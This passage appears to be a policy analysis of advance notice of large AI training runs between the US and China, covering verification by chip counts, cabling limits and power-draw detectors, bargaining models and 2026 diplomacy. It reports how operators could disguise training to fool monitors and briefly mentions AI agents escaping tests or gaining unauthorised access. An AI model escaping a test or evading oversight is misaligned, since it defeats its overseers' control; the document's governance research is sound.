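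They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Computing power seems to belong there too, because the same chips can run a bank's chatbot and then train a model for an air force without any change to the building. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a single run could therefore learn which sites do secret work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

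A notice is easier to check, though, because the recipient only has to learn whether a large run is taking place and roughly how big it is, not whether it is military. Training differs from other uses of the same chips in ways that instruments can detect. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest that states could do better with technologies in the dead zone by managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. They concede that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage. Advance notice of a run falls between these two approaches, because it doesn't limit capabilities but still requires someone to observe development.

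### Proving where the chips are

The low-tech way to check a notice is to count AI chips. Each country would list its AI data centres and the chips inside, inspectors would check a random sample against the list, and cameras would then watch for chips leaving the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates nearly all of this as feasible within a year. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a country has and where it is, which could help a saboteur choose targets. A hidden stock of chips would defeat the method, and inspectors would have trouble finding one because AI chips look like other computer parts from any distance.

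Chips could also report their location. Servers around the world would send each chip a signal and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. This requires no site visits and reveals only the chip's general area. But each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. An estimate from late 2024 put secure versions at least two years away.

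### Proving that known chips are not training

Training a model and using one both consist of basic arithmetic, so it is harder to prove what a chip is doing than where it is. In the general approach, an operator lists what its chips did, proves as many entries as it can, and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Under a notice agreement, it would show that they are too few for an unannounced run.

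An inspector can check an entry by repeating small parts of the job in a data centre that both governments trust and comparing the results. In principle the inspecting government learns only whether they match, but the operator has to hand over its code and model, which may be among the most sensitive things its government has. The two sides also first have to build a data centre that neither suspects of leaking, which was estimated to take one to five years. Even then, chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a job declared as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may take 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and an operator could try to hide other work in the difference.

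Limits on cabling look more practical. Inspectors would divide chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. A slow connection can carry text to and from customers but not the constant updates that thousands of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the network equipment and install cameras without seeing any code, and existing technology would probably be enough. Better methods of training over slow connections would defeat the limits, and the limits would also hinder legitimate work with images and video.

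Cable limits were meant for a ban, but they could also help inspectors check notices. A developer that wanted to use the limited chips for a large training run would have to reconnect them, and the cameras would record it. Inspectors could then match the reconnection against a notice, as a radar crew can with a missile launch. This would only cover the chips the developer says it uses for customers, because it would need to keep its regular training chips outside the limits.

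### Proving a test result

Some notices might depend on a developer's finding that its model has a dangerous skill. A foreign government would want to know that the result was genuine and came from that model. A protected area inside a chip can run the test, compute a short code from the model's weights, and sign that code with the chip's key. If the same code appears when the developer uses the model, the model is the one that was tested. Neither side has to reveal the weights or the test questions.

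Nvidia already sells chips with such an area, but in late 2024 it worked only on one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that a workable version was one to four years away. Someone who stole the key could fake the result. Better hardware also wouldn't help if the test was poor or the developer hadn't tried hard to bring out what the model can do.

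Staff interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology and can help check almost any claim in a notice, including the stated purpose of a run. They work only if employees dare to talk, which is less likely in a secretive state.

### What the 2026 experiments found

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described such checks as untested against deliberate disguise. Researchers tested several checks that year. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current that a chip drew and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were new to their software. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with readings from the chips themselves, but in their hardest case an operator's disguise cut detection to 43%.

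Kimpson (2026), whose paper *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* also summarises those two results, tried the opposite approach. He recorded what a chip's current looked like during permitted work and flagged anything different, rather than teaching software to recognise training. To evade this check, an operator has to make training look like one particular permitted job, which is harder than making it look unlike training. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 chip. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training he hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

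There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 545,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, however. Because a large run uses thousands of chips together, inspectors could also respond only when many monitors raise alarms at once. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector.

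The check also depends on a good recording of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record a permitted job, the alarm goes off whenever the chip does that job, and they soon realise their mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the check can miss later training and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chip is doing during the recording, which probably means reading the operator's code for a while. That would make the check more intrusive than just clamping a sensor to a cable.

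A meter for a whole building would be simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to recognize a large training run from its power use, which rises and falls about once a second as thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. The method follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. Only one of the eight disguises tested worked. At its strongest, that disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result.

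All the power readings were simulated, so the method still needs a trial at a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar pattern of power use would also trigger it. Detecting that training is under way is also easier than measuring it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, conclude that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation took place, though re-running declared work tightens it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another source of evidence, a record of the data entering and leaving a cluster, which doesn't depend on a processor that both sides trust.

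### Better monitoring can mean better spying

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to check a notice, but Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. The analysis that reveals an undeclared run can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are, and how quickly it could put them to military use. A rival can store the data and examine it again in a few years with better AI, so the inspected government has to assume the worst and allows less access. The other government is then less certain and asks for more, and politicians who never wanted the agreement use the uncertainty to demand more still.

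His historical example is the 1963 test ban talks. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Readings from a building meter that show training is under way can also give hints about how the developer does it, because the rhythm of a training run depends on the size of the model, the layout of the work and the type of hardware. Daley says a monitoring system should be able to separate the answer from everything else it collects, and the inspected side should be able to check what was passed on. For example, a meter could sit in a sealed box and report only whether it had detected training. Daley mentions work that measured and reduced leaks in six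 narrow checking tasks, but says it remains conjecture whether this would hold against a state across a whole agreement. He also wants the two sides to test methods together before their positions harden, as seismologists did for nuclear tests, although the seismologists took two decades.

His argument rests on nuclear history and reasoning, because no AI agreement has yet tested it. It is most convincing where a government needs near certainty, since a government that can accept a good deal of doubt has less reason to keep asking for access.

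### When a notice needs less checking than a ban

A state that hides a permitted training run gains only surprise, because it was free to build the model anyway, whereas breaking a ban gives it a model it could not otherwise have had. This suggests that notices need lighter checks than bans. Coe and Vaynman support the general point, since in their model less monitoring is enough when the temptation to cheat is smaller. In their example, limiting a country that can build nuclear weapons to a hundred requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating would change the balance of power less.

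Their condition also shows where the argument could go wrong. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

(*λ* + *t*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *t* is the chance that monitors catch the cheating in a given period, *λ* is the chance that it succeeds in that period, *G* is what success would gain, *k* is the cost of cheating, and *S* is the benefit the state would lose if the agreement collapsed. Solving for *t* gives the detection rate that the agreement needs. The figures below are invented, with *λ* at 0.2.

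| Agreement | Gain from cheating (*G*) | Cost of cheating (*k*) | Value of the agreement (*S*) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large runs | 40 | 1 | 10 | 63% |
| Notice, if worth as much as the ban | 20 | 1 | 10 | 13% |
| Notice, if worth less | 20 | 1 | 4 | 69% |
| Notice, worth less, but runs are costly to hide | 20 | 2.5 | 4 | 22% |

Halving the gain from cheating cuts the required detection rate from 63% to 13%, but only if both sides would be as sorry to lose a notice agreement as a ban. They probably wouldn't be, because a notice agreement lets the race go on. It is therefore worth less to them, and the threat to end it is weaker. In the third row, this cancels the whole advantage. Notices need less checking than a ban only if the gain from lying falls faster than the value of the agreement.

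The delay caused by hiding a run can make declaring it the better choice again. On the illustrative cluster of 200,000 chips, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 17 days. If the disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested slowed training as much at that scale as it did in their tests, the run would take between 33 and 62 days. Few governments would accept a delay of 16 to 45 days to hide a permitted run for the sake of a small surprise.

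A state might well hide a run if it thought surprise could win the race. Daley thinks reciprocal warning appeals to both sides only when neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a state does expect that, it gains nearly as much by hiding a run as by breaking a ban, so the checks have to be nearly as strict as those for a ban. The state in the lead may then refuse to take part.

A government also gains more from lying or staying silent when its rival trusts the notices, because the rival might cut back its own intelligence work or put off an emergency programme when no notice arrives. The rival would be wise to keep watching by other means, even if past notices have been accurate.

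A monitor also has to discover an unannounced run before the developer has finished and copied the model, or it gives no warning. A late discovery still shows that the sender's notices are unreliable, which is useful to know if many more runs are to come but not if the hidden run was decisive.

Light checks reveal least about the purpose of a training run. A meter and a count of chips could show that a run took place, when it started and very roughly how large it was, but not that a developer had described a model trained to break into networks as an ordinary commercial one. Re-running the work or reading the code might show that, but those methods expose the most secrets, and a state that wouldn't accept them to check a ban has even less reason to accept them to check a notice. If the agreement also contains a red line, such as a maximum size for any run, a false notice could conceal a breach,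 so the lighter standard no longer applies.

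## Deciding whether rival AI powers should exchange notices

Suppose a government's main rival in AI offers it a deal. Each side would announce training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP 30 days ahead, in a short format like the specimen notice, and would accept power meters at its largest data centres. Neither side would promise to stop anything. The government can accept, refuse, propose a less detailed notice, or reply that only a limit on such runs is worth negotiating.

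Rival AI powers should start from what each would find out about the other without notices. Developers talk about coming models to investors and journalists, analysts count chip shipments, and intelligence agencies gather more. A notice adds an official date, a rough size and a line about what is new. That may be anything from very little to a great deal of new information, depending on how secretive the country's industry is, so two governments can sign the same text and learn quite different amounts from it.

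### The case for notice

Panic over AI would unfold more slowly than panic over a missile. A government that hears rumours of a rival's huge training run is less likely to use its weapons than to give its own developers emergency money, waive their safety tests or send hackers to find out more. Such decisions are hard to reverse, and they frighten the other side. A notice gives cautious officials evidence to use when a colleague insists that the run must be the decisive one, though it won't help much if none of them believe it.

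Notice also gives a rival time to prepare. In 2026 the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they patched security holes, and planned to do the same with smaller ones, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The government was also consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their upcoming models. Neither the Treasury nor a Chinese bank regulator can count on that kind of help from the other country's companies. Thirty days' notice would give a regulator enough time to decide which parts of the banking system to repair first, though not to finish the repairs.

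The other benefit is a habit of contact, which Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, want Washington and Beijing to form before the first AI crisis. Routine notices would give duty officers something to send in quiet weeks. The unreliable telephone link between the two defence ministries illustrates the risk of relying on a line that governments seldom use. This benefit depends least on what the notices contain, since even dull ones keep a channel working.

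Daley comes closest to recommending notice for its own sake. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more cautious. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, he thinks dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, but that the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

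### The case against

A notice may lead the rival to speed up its own AI programme. An official message that the other side is about to train a larger model is harder to dismiss than a rumour, and ministers who want more money for their own programme will quote it. Supporters can reply that accurate information also corrects exaggerated fears, but the Cold War record suggests this may not slow a build-up. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Better information ended the scare, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

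A notice may also help a thief or a saboteur. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and it calls the deterrent effect of this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The deterrent works only if each state can discover the other's project in time to disable it. Advance notice would therefore strengthen it, because a rival with a month's warning can threaten first and attack only if the threat fails. But the government sending the notice would also be giving its attackers a month to prepare. An expected end date for training would also help thieves, since stolen weights are most valuable when training is nearly complete.

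People who want a ban on large runs object for a different reason. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs that a notice agreement would allow once they were announced. They think nobody knows how to control the systems such runs might produce, so 30 days' notice is of little use. A notice could even make a reckless run look respectable, because the developer's government could say it had followed the agreed procedure. Some politicians share the aim. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand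 times smarter than they are.

Advocates of a ban also fear that governments will agree to exchange notices and never get to the ban. The evidence from the Cold War is mixed. Notice of missile launches did not prevent limits on arms. The duty to announce some launches came in 1971, a year before the first limits on strategic arms, and the wider launch agreement of 1988 came before the cuts in START, signed in 1991. The 1963 test ban gives more support to the fear, because it let nuclear testing continue underground. Governments did not open a comprehensive ban for signature until 1996, and it still isn't in force. The 1963 treaty relieved public anxiety by ending the fallout from most tests, which probably weakened the pressure for a full ban. Notice of a training run doesn't relieve anxiety in that way, so it seems less likely to weaken the demand for a limit.

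A government in the lead may have the opposite fear, that a duty to announce will grow into a duty to ask permission. The United States resisted advance notice of warship passages for that reason. The agreement can address both fears by stating that a notice is not a request for consent and that announcing a training run does not make it safe or lawful. These statements would not satisfy people who think the run could kill everyone.

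### A small model of the bargain

The following model is an illustration with invented values. Two states compete, and exactly one of them is ahead when the next big advance comes. For one of the states, let

- *q* be the chance that it is the one ahead;
- *S* be the value to it of being warned when it is behind;
- *H* be the value to it of surprising its rival when it is ahead.

If the two exchange notices, the state gains *S* with probability 1 − *q* and gives up *H* with probability *q*. Notice therefore pays if

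(1 − *q*)*S* > *qH*.

A state with a *q* of 0.8 will agree to exchange notices only if *S* is more than four times *H*, while a state with a *q* of 0.2 will agree if *S* is more than a quarter of *H*. If *S* equals *H*, the state that expects to be ahead always refuses.

President Trump has described the leading country's side of this calculation fairly exactly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters after the September summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead at a year or more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said earlier in 2026 that he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were leading, which also fits the model, since China would then be the reluctant one. But Bessent also expected the United States to write its own practices and values into any rules,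 and the model leaves out the advantage of setting the rules.

Now add the cost of emergency reactions, which both states bear whoever is ahead. Suppose that without notice one advance in ten sets off an emergency that costs each state 50, and that notice cuts this to one in fifty. Each state then saves (0.10 − 0.02) × 50 = 4 on average. If *E* stands for this saving, notice pays if

(1 − *q*)*S* + *E* > *qH*, which is the same as *q* < (*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *H*).

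With *S* and *H* both at 10 for each state, the range of odds at which both would sign widens as *E* grows.

| Emergency cost that notice saves each state (*E*) | Both states gain if *q* is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | No such range |
| 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

Both governments may overrate their chances of being ahead. If the true odds are even but each believes it will be ahead 75% of the time, then at an *E* of 4 both refuse an agreement that would benefit them both. McGuire's description of the current race suggests some risk of this, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

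The trailing state could also compensate the leader for signing. If *q* is 0.8 and *E* is 4, the leader loses 2 by exchanging notices and its rival gains 10, so any compensation worth between 2 and 10 leaves both better off. China has things Washington wants, such as reliable supplies of rare earths. But such a trade would tie the notices to the tariff dispute, and the joint warning center in Moscow failed partly because it depended on settling other disputes.

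Governments could also put less in the notice. Suppose a shorter message reduces *S* and *H* from 10 to 2.5 but still prevents most of the panic, so that *E* falls only from 4 to 3. The leader with a *q* of 0.8 now gains 1.5 instead of losing 2, and its rival gains 4.5. A leading government that wants calm without giving away its lead should therefore offer a date, a size range and a contact, and hold back most of what a competitor could use.

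All this assumes that notice reduces emergencies. If ministers react to an official warning by demanding a crash programme, notice might instead raise the frequency of emergencies from 10 in every 100 advances to 14. *E* is then −2, and with *S* and *H* at 10 there are no odds at which both states would sign. No government has tried exchanging notices of training runs, so nobody can say whether *E* is positive or negative. The missile record is only a loose guide, because a crew that receives notice of a test has no reason to build more missiles.

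The model also covers only the two states. Both rivals could benefit from notices that made a dangerous run easier to start, but advocates of a ban worry mostly about harm to the rest of the world.

### Why the sums come out differently for missiles

A state gains almost nothing by surprising a rival with a missile test. If *H* is 1 and *S* is 10, a state with a 90% chance of being ahead would still agree to exchange notices, even if it gained nothing from avoiding emergencies.

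With AI, *H* may be far larger, because a developer that pulls ahead could use its model to speed up its next one and never lose the lead. If *H* is 100, while *S* is still 10 and *E* is 4, only a state with less than a 13% chance of being ahead would agree. At even odds, *E* would have to exceed 45. *S* could rise to match *H* only if the warned state had something very valuable to do with its month, and it can hardly catch up in that time. It could try to sabotage the run. If that possibility raises *S* to 20 but also raises the sender's loss from 10 to 30, then with *E* at 4 there are again no odds at which both states gain, because the warned state benefits from sabotage at the sender's expense.

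It is unclear how often AI advances are of this kind. If a new model gives its owner an advantage of a few months before competitors catch up, *H* stays modest and the bargain looks more like the one in the table. An agreement is probably easier to sign early, while officials on both sides are unsure who will be ahead. A long withdrawal period, like the 12 months in the 1988 agreement, would keep a state in the arrangement for a while after it pulls ahead.

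A missile launch is over in half an hour, so a recipient who dislikes a notice can do little except protest afterwards. A month's notice of an AI training run that lasts several weeks leaves time for quiet talks, but also for public demands that the developer stop. A government that expects a diplomatic row over every notice will want to send fewer of them.

A defence ministry knows the date of its own missile test, but private companies do most AI development, and they choose when to start training and may change the date overnight. Companies also rent computing power abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If a Chinese firm trained a model on rented chips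 in a third country, the agreement would have to specify who sends the notice. The European rule for military exercises, under which the host state gives notice, would not work here, because the third country might not have signed the agreement and might not know what its customer was doing. The duty should fall on the state where the developer has its headquarters.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

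The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their technology sector, and the meeting produced no joint statement. On 16 November that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, describes this as a precedent for what came later. The pledge was a statement of principle that did not require the governments to exchange messages and included no way to verify compliance.

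Serious talks on incidents began in September 2026. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is a standard diplomatic phrase.

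Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and the White House published its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. The two countries set up their dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of superintelligence, Trump's preferred word for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The summary has one sentence on the incident channel. China's foreign ministry covered both the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement, according to CBS News.

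Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent described his aims again on 10 November, before travelling to China. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, and he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgment in control. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the speech as the launch of the dialogue. Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rules on rented chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

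The summit in Shenzhen therefore opened during a dispute over chips. Trump arrived on 18 November and held talks with Xi the next day. According to China's official account, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control; Trump listed superintelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more co-operation; and both agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted the pledges on AI but no major breakthrough.

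The American account is more specific, but it comes from interviews. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but not weapons, according to Centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*.

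At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said the two countries could build safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems right, and it explains why the two countries found it easier to agree on an incident channel than on advance notice. A report that an AI system has broken into a hospital's network reveals little about its developer's plans, so the leader gives up almost no *H*, and both sides reduce the harm from emergencies. The leader gives up more when it announces its next training run.

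### From an incident channel to a duty of notice

Specialists who spoke to VOA about the planned channel all described messages sent after an event. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

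The channel does not oblige a government to announce anything beforehand. China or the United States could run it perfectly for ten years, reporting every accident within the hour, without ever mentioning a training run. The channel isn't meant to prevent surprise, so whether it does is a poor measure of its success.

It could still supply much of what a notice system needs. Triolo said both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other country, and probably hire technical staff for the work. A government with such a reporting rule could add planned activities to the companies' forms. In Washington, adopting the rule may be the hard part. Trump declared in November that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, and opponents of a domestic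 reporting rule would probably describe it that way even though it isn't global.

The smallest step towards advance notice would be a clause requiring each incident report to include the date on which the developer plans to resume testing. When an agent escapes during a test, its developer will usually stop, repair the test environment and try again, so the recipient would get advance notice of the activity that had just alarmed it. The sender would find this hard to refuse, and it would reveal very little, since the other side would already know about the test.

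The governments could then cover other tests of the same type, including those that have never gone wrong. Agent tests that could spill onto the open internet are the best candidates because the recipient's own networks are at risk and the sender loses almost no competitive advantage by giving a date. Large training runs should come last because *H* is greatest for them and because notice of a run also needs some form of checking, which adds expense and exposure.

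At each stage, the text would have to change from permitting the parties to use a channel ("may") to requiring them to give advance notice ("shall"). It would also need a list of the planned activities covered, a threshold, a lead time, an office that confirms receipt and a rule for quiet periods. If each side had to send a message every month, even to report that it had nothing notifiable planned, staff would keep in practice and a missing message would stand out. European states have a similar rule for military exercises.

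Triolo expects an incident channel to be useful in tense periods, but thinks how long it lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Protection matters even more for notices, because they concern a company's future plans. One leak of an American developer's schedule to a Chinese competitor, or the reverse, could end the exchange. A government should therefore send only information that it could accept becoming public.

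A clause on exchanging notices would fit naturally in the action plan promised in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the clause goes into the plan, the negotiators should be able to keep it in force even if the truce lapses.
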